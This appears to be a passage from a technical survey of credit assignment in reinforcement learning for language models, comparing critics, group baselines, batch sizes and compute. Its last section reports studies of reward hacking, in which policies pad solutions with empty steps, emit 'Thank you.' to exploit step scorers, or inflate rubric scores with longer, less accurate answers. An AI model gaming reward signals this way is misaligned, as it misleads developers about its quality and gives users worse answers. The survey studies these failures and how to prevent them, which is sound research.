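Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. The *coverage* coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the old one does. For a given error and coverage, the bound on $N$ grows with $H^3$, so a task with ten times as many steps may need 1,000 times as many rollouts.

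The totals are enough even though overrating one step and underrating another by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. The proof relies on different rollouts passing through the same state. Suppose openings A and B lead to the same state, from which endings C and D are both possible, and the total rewards are as follows.

| | Ending C | Ending D |
|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Opening B | 0.6 | 0.1 |

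We can tell from the totals that A is worth 0.3 more than B, and that C is worth 0.5 more than D. Subtracting 0.1 from the value of each opening and adding 0.1 to the value of each ending would fit the totals equally well, but the best policy would be the same.

More generally, if the estimated rewards fit the totals, the errors before and after a frequently visited state must each be nearly constant. Otherwise, some openings and endings would combine to give the wrong total. The new policy reaches the other states at most $C$ times as often as the old one, so the estimates also work for the new policy.

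Simpler analyses compare how often the two policies produce each whole rollout, and this ratio can be very large. If a task has 20 steps with two possible actions each and the old policy chooses at random, a new policy that always picks the first action produces its rollout about a million times as often as the old one does. But if the state doesn't record earlier choices, the new policy takes the first action in any state only twice as often, so $C$ is 2.

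Language models lose most of this benefit because their state is all the text so far. Rollouts with different openings therefore never share a state, and $C$ becomes as large as the ratio for whole rollouts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level training. Learning from step rewards also needs good coverage, so the comparison still holds, but both guarantees may then require an impractical number of rollouts. The theorem also does not cover the usual case, in which the model generates new rollouts as it trains.

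The theorem also assumes that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards. When a person marks a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer, the label contains information that the outcome does not. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such labels are unnecessary.

Some methods estimate step rewards from sampled continuations. If the reward for each step is the advantage under any fixed policy $\mu$, the best policy stays the same, because the expected sum of these advantages is the new policy's expected reward minus $\mu$'s, which is constant. This supports using a second model to measure progress, as Setlur and colleagues do. Rewarding the chance of success after each step, instead of the change in it, has no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a task where this leads to a policy whose score is at least 1/3 lower than the best policy's on a scale from 0 to 1.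 Neither result shows how quickly training finds the best policy.

### How the effect of an early step fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about long tasks. He groups texts with the same meaning into one abstract state and asks how many outcomes are needed to tell whether step $t$ was good or bad. The later steps work the same way whether step $t$ was good or bad. His main assumption is that each later step makes the two cases harder to tell apart, because good and bad states can lead to the same next state.

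The $\chi^2$ divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two cases, starts at $\Delta^2$ after step $t$. Each later step multiplies it by at most $\eta$, which is below 1. As long as the remaining divergence $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1, any test needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes to keep the chances of a false alarm and a missed error to a combined total of $\varepsilon$.

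Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each later step switches it to the other state with probability 0.1. A good step always puts it on track, and a doubtful one does so with probability 0.5. Then $\Delta^2$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.64. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Steps remaining | Success after the good step | Success after the doubtful step | Outcomes needed, at least |
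|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.4% | 50% | 70 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 50% | 6,100 |
| 50 | 50.0007% | 50% | 4 billion |

For a fixed number of outcomes, no test is reliable beyond a certain distance from the end. Emadi calls this distance the *critical horizon*. With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, it is about 110 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9 and 32 steps if $\eta$ is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps when $\eta$ is 0.9.

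Emadi concludes that long tasks need intermediate checks, because each check only has to detect the effects of the steps since the previous one. With a critical horizon of 110 steps, a 500-step task needs at least four intermediate checks. Emadi also warns against adding up the step labels. If each of 100 steps is independently correct 99% of the time, the average solution has 99 correct steps, but only 37% of solutions contain no error. Multiplying the labels gives the right goal but a very weak gradient early in training, so Emadi suggests moving gradually from the sum to the product.

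The lower bound is less damaging to outcome rewards than it first appears, because a step is hard to evaluate in this model when it barely affects the outcome. In the 50-step example, choosing the good step raises the chance of success by only 0.0007 percentage points, so failing to learn it barely lowers the success rate. If an early mistake is hard to repair, its effect persists and far fewer outcomes are needed to detect it. The bound matters more when many small effects add up, or when people want each step to be correct for its own sake.

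The bound also applies only to tests that use final outcomes alone. A learner that could recognise the on-track and off-track states in the text could estimate the switching probability directly. In 10,000 rollouts, it would observe 500,000 transitions over the last 50 steps, enough to estimate the difference in success to within about 5%. A value model that bootstraps uses a similar idea, but with text it is difficult to recognise when two different passages amount to the same state.

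Emadi suggests that a critic that fails to distinguish early steps may be doing the best it can with the data. The VinePPO experiments fit this explanation poorly, because the critic's errors grew towards the end of an answer, where Emadi's theory predicts the strongest signal.

The two papers are compatible. Jia and colleagues ask how much data is enough to find a good policy when the learner can see the intermediate states and the old policy has visited them often enough. Emadi asks how many final outcomes are needed to judge one particular step. He attributes the difference to coverage, which he says worsens exponentially with length in his setting. But the abstract states he uses overlap and can recur, which should help coverage, so the restriction to final outcomes seems the more important difference.

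### When more data cannot settle the credit

Even unlimited data may not show whether an action helped if the record leaves out something that influenced the action. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the action always matches it, and the reward is always 1.

For example, suppose an agent sees a warning light that the text log does not record. It restarts a server when the light is red and waits when it is green, and the task always succeeds. The log then shows an even mix of restarting and waiting, all with the same reward. The two cases below produce the same log.

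| Light | What the agent does | Case 1: result of the other action | Case 2: result of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Restarts and succeeds | Waiting fails | Waiting succeeds |
| Green | Waits and succeeds | Restarting succeeds | Restarting fails |

In case 1, restarting always works and waiting works half the time, so restarting has an average effect of +0.5. In case 2, the average effect is −0.5. It is impossible to determine which case is true from the text, actions and rewards.

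This problem can arise when logs are incomplete, or when the data comes from people or other agents who saw more than the log records. A hidden part of the environment isn't enough to cause it. If the log contains everything the model read and the model samples its action from the resulting probabilities, the hidden state can influence the choice only through the recorded text. Comparing outcomes over many rollouts then gives the correct average effect for any action the model sometimes takes.

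Restoring the full state and trying both actions removes the ambiguity. Zhang shows that the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if the continuations follow the same policy and scoring rules. A critic, process reward model or judge that reads only the incomplete log cannot resolve the ambiguity, so its scores need checking against these restored runs.

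## Whether denser credit teaches more per rollout and per unit of compute

Finer credit can reduce the updates, rollouts or GPU-hours that training needs, or improve the final model, but one gain doesn't always bring the others. On the smaller model tested, VinePPO needed a ninth as many updates as PPO but still took a third as long, because each update was slower. Rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed made early learning faster but didn't improve the final model.

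Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, connect rollouts and time with a simple formula. If $J$ is performance, $N$ the number of rollouts used and $t$ the time, then

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \frac{dJ}{dN} \times \frac{dN}{dt}.$$

They use it to compare batch sizes, but it also applies to credit assignment. Suppose a critic halves the number of rollouts needed but adds 30% to the GPU time per rollout. Total GPU time then falls by 35%, since 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65. If a resampling method also halves the number of rollouts but triples the GPU time for each, the total rises by 50%.

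*VAPO* claims to match DAPO in 60% of the steps, which is a gain per update. Counting steps leaves out the critic's compute and the rollouts that DAPO's dynamic sampling generates and discards.

### How many papers match budgets

Zhang checked 42 papers on credit assignment for the details needed to judge whether denser credit teaches more per rollout or per unit of compute. Forty compared their method with a baseline that gives credit to whole rollouts, but only 19 of those kept the model, data and budget the same. The other 21 matched some of the three. The comparison did not apply to the remaining two papers. Half of the 42 papers gave a figure for the extra computation their method needs. Only ten repeated the training, including one of the 15 papers on reasoning.

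The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. Zhang also found no paper that systematically tests whether a fixed amount of compute is better used on many rollouts with coarse credit or fewer with fine credit. *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, which appeared after the survey's cut-off in July 2026, comes closest to such a test for critics.

### One comparison at many batch sizes

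Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy objective and the same number of rollouts per update. PPO's critic learned from real outcomes, and λ followed VAPO's formula with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, where a smaller α means more bootstrapping.

The mathematics experiments used a 3-billion-parameter base model, trained for 800 updates at each batch size with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks over three training runs.

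| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

The best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2.7 percentage points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO beat the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and matched the other two.

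The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter terminal agents for 200 updates per run, with one run per setting. They tested the agents on two public benchmarks and on 500 held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks.

| Rollouts per update | Method | Public benchmarks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | GRPO | 29.1% | 52.7% |
| 128 | PPO, α = 0.5 | 33.8% | 56.1% |
| 128 | PPO, α = 1.5 | 32.0% | 58.1% |
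| 512 | GRPO | 32.9% | 61.5% |
| 512 | PPO, α = 0.5 | 37.5% | 66.6% |
| 512 | PPO, α = 1.5 | 38.8% | 62.3% |
| 2,048 | GRPO | 38.9% | 70.8% |
| 2,048 | PPO, α = 0.5 | 39.1% | 69.7% |
| 2,048 | PPO, α = 1.5 | 38.5% | 69.5% |

On the public benchmarks, PPO's lead of up to 5.9 points disappeared at a batch size of 2,048. In both domains, then, the critic did not raise the best accuracy reached with large batches, so these experiments do not support *VAPO*'s argument that critics offer a higher performance ceiling.

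The number of updates was fixed, so total rollouts were proportional to batch size, and comparing batch sizes shows the gain per rollout. In mathematics, PPO with α at 0.5 reached 45.2% with batches of 16, while GRPO reached 44.9% with batches of 64, so the critic saved about three quarters of the rollouts. The saving was smaller with larger batches. PPO's best score with batches of 256 was 47.3%, one point below GRPO's score with batches of 1,024.

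For the agents, PPO with a quarter of GRPO's rollouts did about as well as GRPO or better on the public benchmarks at both steps compared. It did worse on the held-out tasks, reaching at most 58.1% with batches of 128, against 61.5% for GRPO with batches of 512. On those tasks, the critic therefore saved less than three quarters of the rollouts.

### The cost in GPU time

PPO with batches of 128 matched the accuracy of GRPO with batches of 512 on the public benchmarks, using about a quarter of the compute (an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342). But the same GRPO run scored 5.4 points higher than the PPO run on the held-out tasks.

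The estimate of 91 GPU-hours also leaves out about 50 for pretraining the critic, because all the PPO runs shared the same pretrained critic. Including them brings the total to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's. Pretraining used up to 16,000 rollouts, compared with 25,600 for the policy. In mathematics it used up to 3,200, as many as policy training used with batches of four. Some of the critic's lead at the smallest batch size may therefore come from these extra rollouts.

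With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less GPU time, so a rollout with a critic took 22% to 41% more GPU time. In the comparison of 91 with 342 GPU-hours, it took about 6% more. On these figures, a critic saves GPU time if it reduces the number of rollouts needed by more than about 6% to 29%, depending on the comparison.

These figures are estimates of what an efficient implementation would need. They exclude idle time, and Bai and colleagues found that training on single rollouts saved hours over GRPO by reducing it. They also exclude processor time for the terminals, which grows with the number of rollouts and is therefore higher for larger batches.

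### Weaknesses of the comparison

Wei and colleagues used the same learning rate at every batch size, which may exaggerate the critic's saving. Larger batches give more reliable updates, so they usually allow a higher learning rate. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO and raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Batches from 512 to 8,192 rollouts then gave nearly the same progress per rollout. When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

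The square-root rule would raise the learning rate 32-fold when going from a batch of 4 to one of 4,096, so a single rate can't suit both. The GRPO runs with large batches may therefore have used more rollouts than necessary, which would make PPO with smaller batches look more efficient than it is. Li and colleagues also trained with PPO, but on a different model, so their results don't show which method is better.

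Another weakness is that PPO's critics received information hidden from the policy. In mathematics, this was the reference answer and a solution, and withholding them from the critic made little difference to accuracy. For the agents, it was the grading tests and the correct final state of the system. The researchers did not test the agents' critics without this information, so those critics might do worse without it.

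The critic-free baseline could also have been stronger. For the agents, GRPO dropped groups with identical rewards without replacing them, which dynamic sampling would have done, whereas PPO could learn from every rollout. PPO also used a different task for each rollout, while GRPO used 16 rollouts per task. In mathematics, gradient measurements suggested that this difference in sampling tasks mattered little, since groups of 16 were close to the best size for GRPO at every batch size tested.

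Finally, the study used one small starting model in each domain. It also had one training run per setting, so the reported errors for the agents measure only variation between repeated tests.

### Why the lead fades

Wei and colleagues attribute the pattern to the direction of each update. They measure the cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one, because popular optimisers largely ignore the gradient's length. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

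Two properties of an estimator determine this cosine. Its *alignment* $c$ is the cosine between its average and the true gradient. An estimator that is right on average has an alignment of 1, and errors from bootstrapping lower it. Its *noise scale* $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ rollouts,

$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

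The formula roughly follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If the average gradient has length 1, its component along the true gradient is $c$. Random noise adds $\nu/B$ to the squared length of the estimate without changing that component on average, so the cosine is $c$ divided by the new length, $\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$. A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but can't raise the cosine above $c$.

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$.

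| Rollouts per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2} = \frac{0.64 \times 400 - 1 \times 100}{1 - 0.64} \approx 433.$$

Here $P$ is PPO and $G$ is GRPO. Lighter bootstrapping brings PPO's alignment closer to 1, which shrinks the denominator and moves the crossover to larger batches. If the alignments are nearly equal, both methods approach almost the same cosine and end up about equal. This matches the mathematics results, where only the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO fell clearly behind.

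The researchers tested the formula on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. The formula's typical error was 0.015 in Pendulum, where a motor has to swing up a pole and balance it, and 0.003 in HalfCheetah, where a jointed figure has to run forward. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic doesn't always reduce noise. The researchers did not measure PPO's and GRPO's alignment and noise scale separately in the language models, where reusing old rollouts and other details also weaken the link between cosine and progress.

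### Why longer tasks are noisier

Each step adds its own random term to the gradient, so the variance can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The noise scale grows at the same rate if the true gradient stays the same length, and faster if it shrinks, as it may when success becomes rare.

The control tasks let us change the length while keeping everything else the same. The table shows GRPO's noise scale and the smallest batch size at and above which GRPO outperformed PPO with α = 0.1.

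| Steps | Noise scale, Pendulum | Noise scale, HalfCheetah | GRPO ahead from, Pendulum | GRPO ahead from, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 | 65,536 | never, but level at the largest batch |

Making the task 40 times longer raised the noise scale about 41-fold in Pendulum and 28-fold in HalfCheetah. The growth was uneven, and most of Pendulum's increase came between 5 and 25 steps. With lighter bootstrapping, PPO was still ahead in the 200-step HalfCheetah task at the largest batch size, 65,536.

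We can estimate how much a critic could help by assuming that its predictions are perfect and that each step settles an equal share of the uncertainty about the outcome. The noise is then roughly proportional to the sum of the squared credits. With uniform credit, each step's credit includes the full random variation in the outcome. Using the critic only as a baseline removes the variation that earlier steps had already settled, which on average is half. Bootstrapping also removes much of the variation from later steps.

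| Credit from a perfect critic | Noise compared with uniform credit |
|---|---|
| Baseline only, λ = 1 | 1/2 |
| α = 1.5 | 1/3 |
| α = 0.5 | 1/5 |
| α = 0.1 | 1/21 |
| α = 0.05, as in VAPO | 1/41 |
| λ = 0 | 1 divided by the number of steps |

The benefit keeps growing with length only at λ = 0. When λ adapts to the length, as in VAPO's formula, the critic reduces the noise by a fixed factor. Real critics make errors, which add noise and lower the alignment, so heavy bootstrapping helps much less than it does in the table.

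In the control tasks, PPO with λ at 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α at 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. So the critic's advantage over GRPO came mostly from a better baseline and little from bootstrapped credit. These critics also had access to the reward earned so far in the rollout. An outcome-only task has no such running total, so value is harder for a critic to estimate.

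### Other comparisons in control tasks

Earlier results in *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) also support using a critic when batches are small. The study compared PPO with GRPO and four other critic-free baselines on five control tasks, with ten training runs per setting and a million environment steps per run. PPO clearly did best on four tasks. On CartPole, a short balancing task, PPO often reached the maximum score and then collapsed, and the critic-free methods often did better.

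PPO and the critic-free methods trained for the same number of environment steps but differed in more than the critic. PPO updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel environments, while the critic-free methods waited for complete episodes. With 1,000-step episodes, PPO makes almost eight times as many updates from the same experience. At first, only PPO discounted later rewards, and none of the critic-free methods learned HalfCheetah until de Oliveira and colleagues lowered the discount factor. The GRPO groups also combined episodes from different starting points, which makes the group average a poorer baseline than it is for answers to the same prompt.

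By contrast, Wei and colleagues report that *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) found that increasing the number of parallel rollouts can favour sampled baselines over PPO in control tasks. The results are consistent if the better method depends on the batch size.

### Fitting in VAPO's result

VAPO is harder to reconcile with this account. It bootstraps far more heavily, with α = 0.05 instead of 0.1, so the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-20}$ instead of $e^{-10}$. In the mathematics experiments, at a batch size of 256, PPO with α = 0.1 had already lost its lead over GRPO. Yet VAPO, with 512 rollouts per update, scored ten points higher than DAPO on AIME 2024.

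Batch size alone can't explain this, since 512 is above the point where heavily bootstrapped PPO lost its lead. A more promising explanation is that VAPO's responses were long enough to make 512 rollouts a small batch. Experiments by Li and colleagues support this. Their 30-billion-parameter model solved competition problems in responses of up to about 16,000 tokens. When a gradient estimate is mostly noise, its norm shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size. Their estimates followed this pattern almost exactly up to 8,192 rollouts. If VAPO's gradients were as noisy, a large reduction in noise could outweigh a considerable loss of alignment.

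VAPO's critic may also have been more accurate, which would make bootstrapping less harmful. It was part of a 32-billion-parameter system and trained for 50 steps before policy training began. If those steps used VAPO's usual 8,192 rollouts each, the critic trained on about 410,000 rollouts, compared with at most 3,200 for Wei and colleagues' critic in mathematics. Neither paper measures the alignment of the resulting gradients.

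Much of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO may not come from the critic, since the lead shrank to four points when VAPO was trained without imitating correct answers. DAPO's score also came from an earlier paper rather than a matched run.

The two studies agree that too much bootstrapping hurts performance. *VAPO* reports a 15-point drop with a fixed λ, which bootstraps even more on long responses. To settle the question, researchers would have to run VAPO with several values of α and with a group average, at several batch sizes and with the same long responses.

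### Whether the gain grows with the task

With the cosine model, the critic's benefit can be expressed as a multiplier. The next table shows how many rollouts GRPO needs to match PPO's expected cosine, using the same two estimators as before. In the last column, both noise scales are ten times larger, as they might be for a much longer task.

| PPO's batch | GRPO's batch, original task | GRPO's batch, noisier task |
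|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39 (2.4 times) | 41 (2.5 times) |
| 100 | 188 (1.9 times) | 247 (2.5 times) |
| 433 | 433 (equal) | 959 (2.2 times) |
| 4,096 | 666 (0.2 times) | 4,237 (about equal) |

For a given batch size, the gain therefore grows as the task gets noisier, but here it cannot exceed 2.56, which is $c^2/\nu$ for PPO divided by $c^2/\nu$ for GRPO. Longer tasks mainly widen the range of batch sizes over which the critic helps. They raise the limit only if the critic's noise grows more slowly than that of uniform credit, which requires the critic's predictions to stay accurate on long tasks.

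Denser credit may not teach more. In the 200-step HalfCheetah task, heavily bootstrapped PPO lost its lead at batch sizes of 256 and above, even though GRPO's noise was at its highest. When a critic becomes less accurate as tasks lengthen, it loses alignment, which can cancel the benefit of lower noise.

Evidence from language models suggests, but does not establish, that longer rollouts favour critics. PPO with α at 0.5 lost its lead at a batch size of 1,024 rollouts in mathematics and 2,048 in terminal tasks. With α at 1.5, it lost its lead at 256 and 2,048. But the two settings used different models and numbers of updates, and each batch size was four times the one before, so the exact crossover points are uncertain. Zhang also conjectures that fine-grained credit becomes more worthwhile as rollouts lengthen.

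The case for a critic is stronger when measured by cost. Long agent tasks need test environments, tool calls and sometimes judge models, and a critic doesn't make any of these more expensive. If a rollout costs 1 unit and the critic adds 0.3, the critic must reduce the number of rollouts by at least 23% to break even. If the environments, tool calls and judges raise the cost of a rollout to 2 units, the required reduction is only 13%. High costs also push developers towards smaller batches, where critics help most.

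A critic is therefore most likely to help when training agents whose rollouts take a lot of compute, with a few hundred rollouts per update. For short mathematics problems, with a thousand or more rollouts per update that each take little compute, a group average is usually the better choice. Resampling, process reward models and turn-level credit may follow the same pattern, because they also reduce noise and can introduce bias, but they have not yet been compared across as many batch sizes.

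## Whether denser rewards give the model more to exploit

Many methods for denser credit add a learned score to the outcome reward. Training then raises that score in whatever way is easiest, which may not be what the developers intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes any such score as a compressed version of what people want. A sound proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score, and the fabricated one may be easier to write.

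Scoring every step makes this worse in two ways. First, the scorer has to judge a huge variety of partial solutions. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so as the policy changes, a reward model has to judge text less and less like its training data. Second, the policy can collect a step score many times. If a scorer overrates a certain kind of empty sentence by 0.5 and the policy writes 100 of them, the sum of step scores is too high by 50, whereas a single score for the whole answer with the same error is too high by only 0.5.

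### Padding a solution with easy steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed a model exploiting step-level rewards in mathematics. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct using PPO, with a reward for a correct answer plus a process reward model's score after every step. The model wrote longer solutions and divided them into more and more steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. One solution received a total reward of 146, although no step could score above 1 and a correct answer was worth 5.

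To confirm the cause, the researchers added nonsense steps to correct solutions or repeated one of their steps. The padded versions received far more reward than the originals, even with a fixed penalty for each step.

They proposed two remedies. If $s_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, *Clip* replaces it with

$$\min(s_k - \eta,\ 0),$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. Sound steps then earn nothing and doubtful ones incur a penalty, so padding brings no gain.

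*Delta* gives step $k$ the reward $s_k - s_{k+1}$ and ignores the score of the last step, $K$. The sign looks wrong, because a step earns more when the next one scores worse. But the credit for a step includes all the rewards that follow it, and these add up to

$$(s_k - s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} - s_{k+2}) + \dots + s_{K-1} = s_k.$$

Each step therefore receives credit for its own score and for the outcome, however many steps follow. The process rewards for the whole solution add up to the first step's score, which is at most 1. An extra step still gets credit for its own score while the final step gets none, so the model is rewarded for delaying the end of its solution. Applying Clip first fixes this by reducing a sound step's score to zero.

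| Reward added to the answer check | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 30.6% |
| Learned score for the whole answer | 30.6% |
| PRM score for every step, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Clip | 30.3% |
| Delta | 30.7% |
| Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The model scored 24.9% before training, so the plain PRM reward made it much worse. The remedies prevented the collapse, but the best version gained less than one point over the answer check alone. The learned score for the whole answer did no harm, which suggests that the damage came from giving the model that score at every step.

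### Replacing the sum with the minimum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also blame summing step scores. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score. The table compares the options on four made-up solutions. The padding is six restatements that score 0.95 each, the threshold for Clip is 0.8, and the figures exclude any reward from an answer check.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Clip | Delta |
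|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correct, padded | The same, plus six of 0.95 | 9.0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, padded | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3, plus six of 0.95 | 7.8 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The sum gives the padded wrong solution more than twice the reward of the unpadded correct one. The minimum ranks those two correctly and doesn't reward padding, but it ranks "Thank you." first. Clip also ranks "Thank you." first, and Delta doesn't distinguish the correct solutions from the wrong one, so Clip and Delta both need the answer check.

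In practice, PURE uses a weighted average that gives the lowest scores the most weight. With the paper's settings, the correct solution would score 0.76 and its padded version 0.80, so a small incentive to pad remains.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on human step labels and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. When they summed its scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before this training. The PRM had scored planning steps highly and mistaken calculations poorly, so the model learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. Adding an answer check on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

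With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for an answer check alone. It also took only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. But the policy still learned to exploit the PRM, and by step 270 it had begun to write replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text so far, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even though no solution followed. The same exploitation occurred in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

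The baseline can also give the model something to exploit. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other responses at every step. This subtracted more in total from responses with more steps, and the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

The best results came from the minimum combined with an answer check on 800 of the 8,000 problems. Training remained stable, and average accuracy reached 53.3%. Nearly all of the five-point lead over the answer check alone comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, on which accuracy was 82.5% compared with 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead was 0.6 points. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a few checked answers prevent hacking more strongly than the claim that step scores improve the final model.

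Problems also arise when step scores aren't summed. In the VeriGate experiments, a policy rewarded only with the product of a PRM's step scores did much worse than GRPO, even though extra steps can never raise a product. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward checks. In one, rephrasing the responses of a policy trained against a PRM removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of that gain depended on wording. Rewarding the text of the reasoning can also make that text less informative about what the model is doing, because the model learns to write what scores well.

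### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

A model can earn the points for each rubric criterion only once, so its total reward is limited. But it can still learn to earn points without meeting the criteria, or to meet them with worse answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models not used in training checked the same responses against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how often all three of these models rejected the credit that the policy had newly gained on rubric criteria.

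| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credit rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the independent score levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving. The most common grading error, about a third of the cases, was giving full credit to a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many.

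A better judge did not solve the second problem. The three independent judges preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared the responses without a rubric. They rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

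The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing desirable content is much easier than listing every way an answer could go wrong. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Each setting had only one training run, and the judges without a rubric are also models with their own biases, so the direction of the result is more certain than the exact percentages.

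In *MetaRubric* (2026), training reward similarly rose while independent scores fell. The paper found that a judge can give a high score for a criterion even when the response omits the required content, and proposes subtracting this "vacuous credit" from the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead uses a random part of the rubric each time, so that the policy can't rely on any single criterion.

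A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the score's accuracy among the best responses is what matters, because training moves the policy towards high scores. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of ordinary answers but gives full marks to any answer that opens with a certain phrase. If almost no ordinary answer opens with it, a test before training won't reveal the fault, but the policy can learn during training to open every answer that way.

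Training with a rubric doesn't always lead the model to exploit it. Bansal and colleagues evaluated the answers produced with their rewritten search queries using two judges that didn't see the rubric. With three retrieved passages, adding the rubric to the graded retrieval reward raised the score from one judge, OpenCompass, from 0.637 to 0.648. The other measures also improved at every rubric weight the researchers tried. The gains were only about one point on a 100-point scale, but the scores rose along with the training reward. Part of that reward depended on whether the search found the right passages, which is hard to fake with wording.

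### Why a critic's errors are less dangerous

A value model also makes mistakes, but its predictions are not part of the reward. Suppose it raises its prediction by 0.3 whenever the language model writes "I have checked this carefully", although the phrase doesn't affect success. At λ = 1, the value model is only a baseline, so the mistake doesn't reinforce the phrase. At λ = 0, the phrase receives +0.3 and the text after it receives −0.3. Training then makes the phrase more likely, even though the total for the rollout stays the same.

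If the critic keeps learning from real outcomes, this mistake should disappear, because rollouts with the phrase succeed no more often than others. A PRM with fixed parameters would keep rewarding the phrase.

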